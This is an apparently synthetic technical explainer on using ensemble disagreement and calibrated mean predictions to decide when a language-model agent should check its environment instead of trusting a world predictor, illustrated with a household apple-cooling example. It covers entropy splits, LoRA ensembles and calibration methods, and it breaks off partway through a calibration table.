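# Using ensemble uncertainty to decide when a language-model world predictor should check the environment

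## The choice between trusting a prediction and checking the world

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, editing code or moving a robot around a kitchen. It seldom has all the facts it needs, such as what is in a closed cupboard or what a new program will do when run. The agent can check, which takes extra steps, time or money. Or it can use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the answer, and carry on as if the prediction were true.

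Checking the environment can be slow or harmful. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives examples of slow checks: a robot moves only as fast as its hardware allows, a single machine-learning training run can take days, and validating a scientific result can take months. On a live user account, a first attempt may do irreversible harm. A prediction takes seconds and harms nobody until the agent acts on it. If the prediction is wrong, though, the agent has to deal with the error later, perhaps after taking several more steps that depend on it.

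A gate is the rule that decides, for each prediction, whether the agent trusts it or checks the environment. One natural design gives the same question to several predictors, the members of an ensemble, and measures how much their answers differ. If the answers differ widely, most of them must be wrong, and the agent should probably check. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the answer is obvious or that the evidence is not enough to determine it.

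### What a world predictor takes in and returns

The idea of giving an agent a model of its surroundings is older than language models. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The paper also cites Yann LeCun's proposal that such a model should fill in what is missing from the agent's picture of the present and predict the results of imagined actions.

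A *world predictor* is a language model that predicts what an action in an environment will produce, or a fact about the environment that the agent hasn't observed. To predict an action's result, it takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a text description of what comes next. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) lists webpages, terminal output and a user's reply among the things it may have to describe. To predict a fact, it takes the agent's observations so far and a statement such as "the apple is cold", and returns the probability that the statement is true.

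In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that even in a text game, the text doesn't reveal everything, such as what is inside a closed drawer. If the proposed action is to open that drawer, the predictor has to guess the contents from its general knowledge of drawers. If it predicts a spoon, the prediction reads just as smoothly whether or not the drawer contains one.

The most recent broad measurement, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks covering code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each task gives the model the record of an interaction and one last action, and the model predicts the response. A grader then compares the prediction with the response the researchers got by executing the action. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right. Averaged over all 20 models,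 success was 43.49% where the action changed nothing and 5.10% where its effects reached things that the action did not name. These averages slightly understate how well the models predict, because they count refusals as failures, and four models refused nearly 3,700 times in total. In 53% of the wrong answers, at least one value contradicted the real one. A wrong number in a well-formed reply can look just like a right one, so an agent cannot tell good predictions from bad by reading them.

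Small, rule-bound worlds are much easier to predict. For *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained models on a household game. Starting from a full description of the house, the models made predictions that matched the game's next message exactly more than 99% of the time. A working agent does not have such a description to give the model.

### Queries, guesses and a cold apple

A *query* is an interaction with the real environment made to learn the true answer, and it takes steps, time or money. A *guess* is a prediction that the agent uses in place of a query. Asking the language model a question is not a query, because the model is not the real environment.

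Querying the environment can take several steps and can change the environment. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated home that researchers now use widely to test agents. Its objects are often in drawers and cabinets, which the agent has to open and search. To learn whether there is an egg in the fridge, the agent must take two steps, going to the fridge and then opening it. This leaves the fridge open and also reveals whatever else is on the shelves. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) accordingly treats a query as a group of steps that count against the same limit as the steps of the task itself.

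The running example is a simplified version of an ALFWorld task, cooling an object and putting it somewhere. A household agent must put a cold apple in a microwave. It has found an apple on the counter but cannot see whether the apple is cold. Checking takes 2 steps, one to fetch a thermometer and one to use it. If the agent mistakes a warm apple for a cold one, it needs 10 extra steps to take the apple out of the microwave, carry it to the fridge, cool it and bring it back. The opposite mistake sends a cold apple to the fridge unnecessarily, which for simplicity also adds 10 steps. A right guess adds no steps. Each of the five ensemble members returns a probability that the apple is cold.

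These figures are invented to illustrate the tradeoff. Over ten such apples, an agent that always checks uses 20 extra steps. Each mistake takes 10 steps, so an agent that always guesses uses fewer only if it makes fewer than two mistakes.

### Uncertainty that training removes, and uncertainty that looking removes

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the predictor has not learned. For example, a model trained on little text about kitchens may give an uncertain prediction about whether a minute in the fridge is enough to cool an apple, and more training would remove that uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is what remains after a predictor has learned all it can from the inputs it receives. Ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

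Writers use both terms in conflicting ways, and a position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), advises anyone who uses them to define them. The phrase "from the inputs it receives" matters because adding a photograph of the thermometer to the inputs removes uncertainty that no training could have removed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a formal version of this point, that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the modeller.

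The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this uncertainty as one that additional information cannot reduce, and notes that no extra context or training data would let a language model do better than 50% on a fair toss. This is true before the toss. If the coin has already landed and is hidden under a cup, the predictor should still answer 50%, but the agent can lift the cup and see the result.

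Aleatoric uncertainty covers two situations in which an agent should behave quite differently. The coin under the cup is a *hidden present fact*, which the agent can settle by looking even if no amount of training would have made it predictable. The coin in the air is a *random future outcome*. It has not been determined yet, and when the agent acts it gets a single draw. Suppose that the latch on the microwave door catches four times in five, purely by chance. A perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.8 that it will catch, and after the agent pushes the door, the right answer for the next push is still 0.8. The agent can't check the result of a push before making it, and should therefore decide whether the push is worth the risk.

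An agent that relies on simulated futures can easily confuse chance with its own ignorance of the present. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, give the example of a car about to change lanes when another vehicle may be in its blind spot. If a predictor simulates the manoeuvre several times, some of the simulations may end in a collision. The variation could come from chance events on the road or from ignorance of what is in the blind spot now, and only the second is a reason to look. Kumar and colleagues argue that it is better to ask about the present directly.

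The distinction matters for the gate because disagreement can be zero while much is still uncertain. Suppose the apple is not on the counter and is equally likely to be in any of ten closed cupboards. If each of the five members gives every cupboard a probability of 0.1, disagreement is zero, and a gate that uses only disagreement will not send the agent to look. If the agent opens the doors one at a time, at 2 steps a door, it finds the apple after 5.5 doors on average, or 11 steps. If it instead plans around one named cupboard and loses 10 steps each time the plan fails, it will be wrong 4.5 times on average before it names the right one, losing 45 steps.

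Breaking the problem into ten yes/no questions, one for each cupboard, makes things worse. The ensemble members each give a probability of 0.1 that the apple is in a given cupboard, so "no" is right nine times in ten. If a mistake wastes 10 steps, guessing "no" wastes 1 step on average, while a check takes 2. An agent that compares these numbers separately for each cupboard will guess "no" all ten times and conclude that the apple is in none of them.

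ALFWorld places each object at random, with equal chances, among the receptacles allowed for it, so even a predictor that had learned everything about the game would give each of those receptacles the same probability. Kumar and colleagues wrote this knowledge by hand as a list of possible places. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program removes that place from the list and divides its probability among the rest. With every model tested, agents that had both the list and a separate tool that warned them of invalid actions did better than agents with neither. In one episode, the game had put an egg in the rubbish bin. An agent with only the warning tool searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of steps. With the list, the agent tried the sensible places, checked which ones were left, and found the egg. The list was useful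 because it showed the agent where the egg might still be, even though it didn't identify the exact place.

In the ten-cupboard case, the agent should look even though the request is unambiguous and a fully trained predictor has no epistemic uncertainty. A common rule of thumb seems sound but doesn't cover this case. The rule, as given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), matches kinds of uncertainty with actions: an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and epistemic uncertainty about a fact calls for looking the fact up or deferring.

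### Where the disagreement signal came from

The modern method of estimating uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks starts with *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; published at a conference in 2017). They trained the same network several times, with different random starting points and the data in a different order, and averaged the probabilities. They recommended five networks as the default. The combined prediction became less certain on inputs unlike the training data, something single networks do badly.

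Researchers in robotics and games then used this to guide exploration. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained an ensemble to predict the results of actions and rewarded the agent for going where the members disagreed most. They tested it in Atari games with added randomness, in simulators, and on a real robot that learned to handle objects from scratch. Earlier curiosity-driven agents tended to get stuck wherever the environment was random, because random outcomes remain surprising however often the agent sees them.

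Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, added planning. Their agent, Plan2Explore, imagines sequences of actions inside its own world model and heads for states where it expects disagreement, before it has visited them. Five small networks each predict a numerical summary of the next camera image, and the measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions:

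D = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σₖ (μₖ − μ′)²

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ′ is the average prediction. On 20 simulated control tasks, the agent explored without reward and learned the task only afterwards. It performed nearly as well as an agent that had received rewards throughout.

With enough data, D falls to zero even where the next image remains a matter of chance, as the researchers intended. Each network learns by minimising squared error, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of what can happen next, so all five networks arrive at that same average. Sekar and colleagues also express this in terms of information. The amount the agent can expect to learn about the right model equals the total uncertainty of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions. For the ten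 cupboards, both terms are log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, so the agent can expect to learn nothing about the right model.

This is right for an explorer, because its goal is to improve its model and there is nothing more to learn about an apple that turns up in a random cupboard. The household agent's goal is to find the apple, so a gate that uses the explorer's signal needs a second signal as well. The mean prediction is the obvious candidate, but the ten confident-looking answers of "no" show that it can also mislead if the agent considers each question separately.

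More recent work studies this choice in language-model agents. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let the agent choose at every step whether to simulate an action or execute it for real. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, even a perfectly accurate simulator did not by itself improve decisions, because agents often failed to use it when it would have helped, or misused what it returned. This is some reason to make the choice with an explicit rule. Qu's household planner uses a rule based on an ensemble. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a rule for machine-learning programs, where checking means running the program. A language model predicts how the run would end, and the rule uses the probability of the most likely outcome to decide whether to run it. This probability measures a single model's confidence rather than disagreement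 within an ensemble, so evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the other. Results for disagreement are mixed in vision-based world models, where its use is better established. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that it ranks one-step prediction errors on familiar data, but that its ranking falls to near chance over longer imagined sequences.

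## Building the ensemble and measuring its disagreement

A gate that relies on disagreement needs several predictions of the same fact and a measure of how much they differ. The formulas for this measure are short and work on any set of probabilities. Whether high disagreement indicates missing knowledge depends on what made the ensemble members differ, and the methods of creating members that use the least compute tend to produce similar ones.

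### The mean, the spread and the entropy split

Each member has to return a probability. For a yes/no fact, a program can read the probabilities that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.9. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) does this with the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the strongest models do not consistently provide word probabilities. Without them, the program must either ask the model to write down a number, which takes little computation but has little theory behind it, or call the model repeatedly and count the answers.

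Write p₁ to p_K for the probabilities from K members. The mean prediction and the ensemble uncertainty are

μ = (1/K) × Σₖ pₖ

σ = √[ (1/K) × Σₖ (pₖ − μ)² ]

σ is 0 when all members agree. It cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches when half the members answer 0 and the other half 1. Some writers divide by K − 1 instead of K, as Sekar and colleagues did for Plan2Explore, and with small ensembles the choice matters: it raises σ by 12% with five members and by 41% with two. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make an equivalent correction so that they can compare ensembles of different sizes. Anyone who sets a threshold with five members and later drops to two should do the same.

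The other common measure uses entropy, which for a yes/no fact is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction, minus the mean entropy of the members:

I = H(μ) − (1/K) × Σₖ H(pₖ)

The subtracted term is the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, so I is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from their disagreement. Sekar and colleagues used the same difference to express how much an exploring agent can expect to learn.

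Suppose that five members estimate the probability that the apple is cold in three different kitchens:

| Fact | Members' probabilities | μ | σ | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.014 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
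| C | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.866 | 0.233 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Facts A and B have the same σ, although the members' predictions are at chance in A and nearly certain in B. A gate that used σ alone would treat them alike, even though a guess about A would be wrong half the time. In C, the mean prediction implies that a guess would waste 1.34 steps on average, fewer than the 2 steps a check takes, so only the members' disagreement could be a reason to check the apple. It is a good reason if the fifth member's training covered something the others' did not, but not if that member is just a worse predictor.

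σ and mutual information usually put facts in a similar order, but mutual information counts a given spread for more when the mean is close to 0 or 1. B has over six times as much of it as A. This seems reasonable, since moving from 0.94 to 0.98 cuts the chance of a warm apple by two thirds, while moving from 0.48 to 0.52 changes very little.

### Why yes/no votes add nothing to the mean

If the members return only yes (1) or no (0), σ carries no information beyond μ. The square of 0 is 0 and the square of 1 is 1, so the average of the squares is the same as the average of the answers:

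σ² = (1/K) × Σₖ pₖ² − μ² = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

Hence σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), so σ adds no information beyond μ. For example, four yes votes out of five always give a μ of 0.8 and a σ of 0.4. Mutual information doesn't add any either, because a bare vote has zero entropy and I is then equal to H(μ). *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) similarly observes that when repeated samples have two possible answers, the share of the most frequent answer and the entropy are monotonically related, so they rank questions in the same order of certainty.

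Votes also scramble the three facts. If 0.50 and above counts as yes, A becomes three votes to two, with a σ of 0.49. B becomes unanimous, with a σ of 0, and C splits four to one, with a σ of 0.4. A now appears to have the most disagreement, though its members barely differed. The reason is that the total variance has two parts, much like the entropy:

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + (1/K) × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

For C, this is 0.116 = 0.054 + 0.062. With votes, the last term is zero, and all of the members' individual uncertainty becomes disagreement between them. Since σ then depends only on μ, a gate with a margin on μ and a threshold on σ is just a gate on μ with two settings.

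### Asking one model several times

The simplest ensemble is one model, with the same weights and prompt, that answers a question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. An ensemble of five requires five calls for every fact, which Oh and colleagues consider prohibitive for agents on long tasks. If the model answers yes or no immediately, the samples are votes that only estimate a probability, which a program with access to the model's token probabilities could read in one call. A model that reasons before it answers may arrive at a different probability each time, and σ then adds information about how much the conclusion depends on the path the reasoning took.

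This variation is sometimes just sampling noise. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons. The model consistently gave the right answer, John Astin, when it always took the most likely next word, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when it sampled words according to their probabilities.

Sampling also detects gaps in a model's knowledge. Taparia and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with fixed answers, five samples gave 0.731 for Llama 3 8B and 0.636 for Gemma. Because the correct answers are fixed, the variation must partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration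 in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation between samples as a mixture of both kinds of uncertainty. But sampling misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated every time were wrong.

Another way to vary the members is to reword the question for each one. This again takes one call per member, and the paraphrases also have to be written. Taparia and colleagues had a small model write five paraphrases of each question and took the single most likely answer to each. On TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.761 for Gemma, well above sampling, and 0.705 for Llama, slightly below it. Both methods failed on school maths problems. Their AUROCs for Gemma were 0.334 and 0.383, so its wrong answers tended to be more consistent than its right ones.

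The source of this variation is less clear, and writers have given it opposite labels. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) counts variation between paraphrases as epistemic and variation within each one as aleatoric. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method by Hou and colleagues that compares clarified versions of an ambiguous prompt. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the clarifications are meant to rule out uncertainty in the data, so the uncertainty that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

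Both choices make sense, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a question fixed and a clarification changes it. If the predictor gives different answers to "is the apple cold?" and "has the apple been chilled?", it is unreliable and the agent should check the environment. If it gives different answers when "cold" is clarified as "colder than the room" or "as cold as the fridge", both answers may be right, and measuring the apple's temperature won't help until someone specifies which meaning is intended. The ensemble used for a gate should therefore be made of paraphrases.

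### Asking different models

Members from different developers can differ in training data, architecture and training methods, so they are more likely to make different mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the variation among one model's answers with the disagreement in meaning between models. Across a wide range of models and datasets, this combination outperformed methods that use one model's consistency alone, and it needed only the models' text output. The paper also warns that models with similar training data may disagree too little.

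This approach requires access to several models of comparable quality. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that an ensemble of unequal members can beat its average member without beating its best one. If the fifth member in the fact C example is simply a weaker model, σ measures that weakness. Models also differ in how extreme their stated probabilities are. Combining a model that gives moderate probabilities with one that gives extreme ones will produce some spread on every fact, including those on which they agree, unless the designer first adjusts for the difference.

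### Training several members cheaply

The original deep ensembles trained every network from scratch. For a large language model this is out of reach for most developers, and even storing the copies is a burden: Wang and colleagues give 25 GB for one copy of LLaMA-13b. Their solution, the LoRA ensemble, uses *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original ones. For each adapted weight matrix W, a member uses

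Wₖ = W + α × BₖAₖ

where W stays frozen, α is a constant, and Aₖ and Bₖ are narrow matrices that member k learns for itself. Bₖ starts at zero, so all members begin as the same model. They drift apart because Aₖ starts at random values and because each member sees the training examples in a different order. An adapter for LLaMA-13b takes up about 30 MB, and a GPU can load it in a tenth of a second.

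Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The averaged answers were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter's. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the ensemble got 83% right, against 52% for an ensemble that retrained only the model's last layer. Monte Carlo dropout, another low-compute alternative, makes members by switching off random parts of a single adapter's input. It improved only marginally over a single adapter. These comparisons concern the quality of μ. Wang and colleagues also used the confidence of the averaged answer to detect questions from unfamiliar subjects, so their results don't show whether σ picks out mistakes.

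*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) examined disagreement among five adapters on Mistral-7b. After training on CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's mutual information tended to be higher on exam questions than on everyday ones, as one would hope, though with a large overlap. Many of its wrong answers to science and maths questions combined high entropy with low mutual information. The members were unsure together, as in fact A, so a gate based only on disagreement would have let these errors through. When Balabanov and Linander trained the ensemble on science and maths questions instead, mutual information was higher on new science and maths questions than on the other datasets. They attributed this to the subject being difficult for the model.

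In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) applied the idea mostly to image classification. Their 16-member ensemble had about 14 times fewer parameters than 16 full networks and made predictions more than 5 times faster, though training took about as long. It was also more accurate on a standard image test (82.5% against 79.8%), and they found its members more diverse. But the full networks all started from the same pretrained network too, so the comparison cannot show how much diversity is lost by sharing a starting point.

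Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured that cost directly. They trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately, and compared them with models trained separately from the beginning. The share of disagreement lost followed a simple curve:

share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members have in common. Members that separate halfway lose about 63% of the disagreement, and members that separate for the last tenth lose about 82%. Pairs of adapters did worse still, with 2 to 4 times less disagreement than pairs that continued from the same point with all their weights free to change. That point was 62.5% of the way through, where the curve predicts that about 30% of the disagreement survives. The adapters would then keep somewhere between 8% and 15%. The models were far smaller than those that agents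 use, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, an adapter on a commercial model shares almost all of its training with its neighbours. Rewarding members for being different did not solve the problem: it increased the disagreement but made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

A small σ would do no harm if the adapters shrank all disagreements in the same proportion, because the designer could lower the threshold to match. The test by Taparia and colleagues is discouraging on this point. On the TriviaQA questions where samples and paraphrases had worked, an ensemble of five adapters had an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama and 0.498 for Gemma, which is no better than chance. On school maths problems, the AUROCs were 0.598 and 0.500. But each adapter gave only its most likely answer, which small differences in probability seldom change, so a σ computed from the adapters'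 probabilities might do better.

*Bayesian adapters* replace the fixed set of members with a probability distribution over the adapter's weights, from which the program can draw any number of members. One method, the Laplace approximation, trains a single adapter and then fits a bell curve around its weights. Training takes little compute, but each draw still needs its own pass through the model. The variation between draws should reflect missing knowledge, since weights that the data constrain tightly vary little. However, the draws all surround a single trained solution, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such methods produce too little diversity for the same reason as LoRA ensembles.

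Unfamiliar questions still appear to be a problem. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, a method of this family, on Llama 3.1 8B. On science questions like those in its training, C-LoRA was right 87% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6.5 percentage points. On chemistry and physics questions, accuracy fell to 46% and 40%, but confidence fell much less, so the gap grew to 26 and 30 points.

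### Several small heads on one model

The ensemble members that need the least computation are small output layers, or heads, on one shared network. The network processes the input once, and each head turns the result into its own prediction. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game-playing agent whose world model has four such heads, each trained on a different quarter of the data. The paper measured their disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has the same formula as the mutual information above, and found the extra computation negligible. The agent used the disagreement to decide where to explore, which improved its scores within a fixed number of game steps.

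Heads that share so much may agree simply because they have learned the same thing from the same features. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, counter this by adding random weights that stay frozen. Their model, based on Mistral 7B, predicts whether a half-finished solution to a maths problem will turn out right, and its last layer has ten components. During training, the learned weights come to cancel the random ones where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, the random part remains and the predictions scatter, so the design makes the spread reflect missing data.

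Yu and colleagues used the predictions to steer a search for solutions. Taking the spread of the predictions into account helped modestly when the search produced 16 solutions per problem. At least one solution was correct for 90.5% of problems, against 85.8% for a search that ignored the spread. Sampling 16 solutions without a search reached 90.8%. With only one solution per problem, taking the spread into account lowered the search's accuracy from 75.4% to 67.8%.

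Qu's household planner would work with any of these ensembles, since it uses only μ and σ. A developer who can't retrain the model can build an ensemble only from samples, paraphrases and different models. On the evidence so far, paraphrases and a few models of similar quality look like the best choice, provided each returns a probability rather than a vote.

### Comparing predictions written in words

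A world predictor often returns a description, such as what the agent will see when it opens a drawer. "You see a spoon" and "the drawer contains a spoon" differ as text but agree as predictions. The usual solution is to group answers by meaning. Taparia and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computed the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ_c q_c log₂ q_c

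where q_c is the share of group c, with more probable answers counting for more. If three of five equally weighted members predict a spoon, one a fork and one an empty drawer, the entropy is 1.37 bits. This is a vote again, with the weakness of all votes: the doubt of the individual members has disappeared into the total. Grouping can also find disagreement where there is none. If the drawer holds a spoon and a fork and two members mention one item each, both are right but they land in different groups.

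Another option is to compare the members' probabilities token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Cohen and colleagues average the disagreement over the tokens of an observation. For text, this average can hide disagreement about the one word that matters. If members differ by 1 bit over "spoon" and agree on the other 19 tokens, the average is 0.05 bits. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which uses a LoRA ensemble to guide a search for new solutions, computes mutual information at every token and averages only the highest 7% of the values.

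For a gate, it's usually better to have each member fill in a form than write free text. Each member gives a probability for fields such as "the drawer is open" or "the drawer contains a spoon", so each field has its own μ and σ, and the agent can see which fact to check. Qu's planner does this with the separate yes/no facts that a plan depends on. The entropy split also works for fields with more than two options, if H sums over all of them. Balabanov and Linander reduced their model's 32,000 possible tokens to six options: five answer letters and one for everything else. The apple's location should likewise be one field with ten cupboards as options, since ten separate yes/no fields would bring back the ten confident answers of "no".

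The drawback of a form is that someone has to choose its fields in advance. If no field covers whether the drawer is stuck, the ensemble members cannot disagree about it.

### Does the two-way split suit language-model agents?

Mutual information is supposed to isolate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In a 2025 position paper, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that this distinction breaks down for language-model agents, and they ask writers to define both terms.

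They argue in part that the definitions contradict each other even in simple examples. Suppose training has left two candidate predictors for the apple, one certain it is cold and the other certain it is warm. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement, it is at its maximum, with a σ of 0.5 and a mutual information of 1 bit. Other researchers define it by how many candidates are still possible, so with only two left it is close to its minimum.

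Writers also disagree about how to classify errors a model makes because it is too simple for the task. Balabanov and Linander class a model's inability to work out the square root of 123456789 as aleatoric, because further training of the same architecture might not help. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues class errors from limited capacity as epistemic.

The estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite image-classification experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999. On the task meant for either estimate, the other performed about as well. If the same held for a household agent, adding mutual information to a gate would change few of the gate's decisions. Facts A and C show that the two estimates can diverge, but not how often they do.

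Their last argument applies only to agents, which can change their own inputs. The same uncertainty therefore counts as reducible until the agent stops asking questions, and as irreducible afterwards. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also calls the two-way scheme a useful foundation but "too crude" for language models. Taparia and colleagues prefer three sources: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in generating the answer. They acknowledge that these overlap and do not add up to a total.

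Ravanbakhsh and colleagues defend the split by defining it precisely. They show that a well-calibrated model's average prediction loss is exactly the sum of the uncertainty that the input leaves open and the information in the input that the prediction fails to use. They call the second part epistemic. Disagreement captures only some of it, because mistakes that all members share don't show up, but in their experiments the captured share grew with model size. Among the larger public models, disagreement was also better than a single model's entropy at ranking passages by how much of this information the model missed, which they estimated with a still larger model. This is evidence that the split can be useful in language models, at least when the members were trained independently.

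Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the distinction is still useful for choosing which data points to query during training. They also agree that a number is better than a verbal explanation when the recipient is another program that applies a threshold, as a gate does.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' definition holds the input fixed, whereas Kirchhof and colleagues write about agents that can change it. Any one prediction has a fixed input, so the split is well defined, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should look, as in the ten-cupboard example.

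The gate therefore doesn't need to classify its uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues describe methods that start from the task, such as deciding when not to answer, and let any one of several uncertainty estimates block an answer. A gate can use μ and σ the same way, querying the environment if either one warrants it.

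## Calibrating the probabilities and the uncertainty score

A gate needs an accurate estimate of how often its guesses will be wrong. A check takes the household agent 2 steps and a mistake wastes 10, so guessing saves steps on average only if the guess is wrong less than one time in five. A mean prediction of 0.9 that the apple is cold implies a 10% chance of a mistake, which would favor guessing, but only if the prediction is calibrated. It is an average of numbers that language models produced, and it may not match how often such apples are cold. If they are cold only 70% of the time, each guess wastes 3 steps on average, and the agent should check instead.

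The ensemble uncertainty σ is even harder to compare with a number of steps, because it is not a probability. A σ of 0.2, for example, does not mean that something has a 20% chance of happening. The designer has to compare both μ and σ with true answers before a threshold on either can be interpreted in steps.

### Calibration and ranking

Predictions are calibrated if their probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the apples given a 0.8 probability of being cold are cold. A predictor can be calibrated without giving its wrong predictions higher uncertainty scores than its right ones, and vice versa. AUROC measures how well the scores rank wrong predictions above right ones.

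Suppose seven out of ten apples are cold. A predictor that gives every apple a 0.7 probability of being cold is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help an agent choose which apples to check. Another predictor gives 0.99 for each cold apple and 0.95 for each warm one. Its ranking is perfect, and checking every apple below 0.97 would catch all three mistakes. But its probabilities imply about 0.2 mistakes in ten guesses when there are three, and an agent that trusted them would never check.

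A gate needs calibration so that the designer can calculate a threshold by weighing wrong predictions against extra checks. It also needs good ranking, which determines how many steps it can save. Calibration is easier to repair, because a simple function fitted to past predictions can correct the probabilities. The usual corrections keep predictions in the same order, so they don't improve ranking. Accuracy that rises with confidence, as in *MLE-World*, is evidence of good ranking but not of calibration.

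### Fitting a correction

With the gate switched off, the designer runs the agent on tasks not used to build the predictors and records each mean prediction with the true answer. The designer then fits the correction on some of these tasks and tests it on the rest. The split should be by task, because facts from the same kitchen tend to be related, and a test on kitchens already used for fitting would be too easy.

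Correcting μ itself is best, since the average of calibrated predictions may not be calibrated. Suppose warm and cold apples are equally common, and two members, using independent clues, each correctly give a probability of 0.8 that an apple is warm. Together the clues justify 0.94, but the average is still 0.8.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts all predictions with a single number, T:

μ′ / (1 − μ′) = [μ / (1 − μ)]^(1/T)

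The designer chooses the T that makes the recorded answers most probable. A T above 1 pulls predictions towards 0.5. With a T of 2, a prediction of 0.96 (odds of 24 to 1) becomes 0.83 (odds of √24, or about 4.9, to 1). Fitting T takes little data because it is a single number, but temperature scaling can never move a prediction across 0.5, so it could not bring the 0.95 that the predictor gives warm apples below 0.5.

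*Isotonic regression* allows any correction that never decreases as μ rises. It sorts the predictions by μ, and wherever the share of true answers falls as μ rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their average share. Suppose the predictions fall into four equal groups, near 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the apples were cold 50%, 65%, 60% and 75% of the time. The middle two percentages are in the wrong order, so both become 62.5%. Isotonic regression could correct the 0.95 for warm apples to 0 and the 0.99 for cold ones to 1, but it needs more data, because the value for a small group depends largely on chance.

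### Measuring the error that remains

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and frequency:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |f_b − m_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, m_b is the average prediction in the bin, and f_b is the share of its facts that turned out to be true. For 100 invented apples:

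| Mean prediction | Apples | Average prediction | Share cold | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
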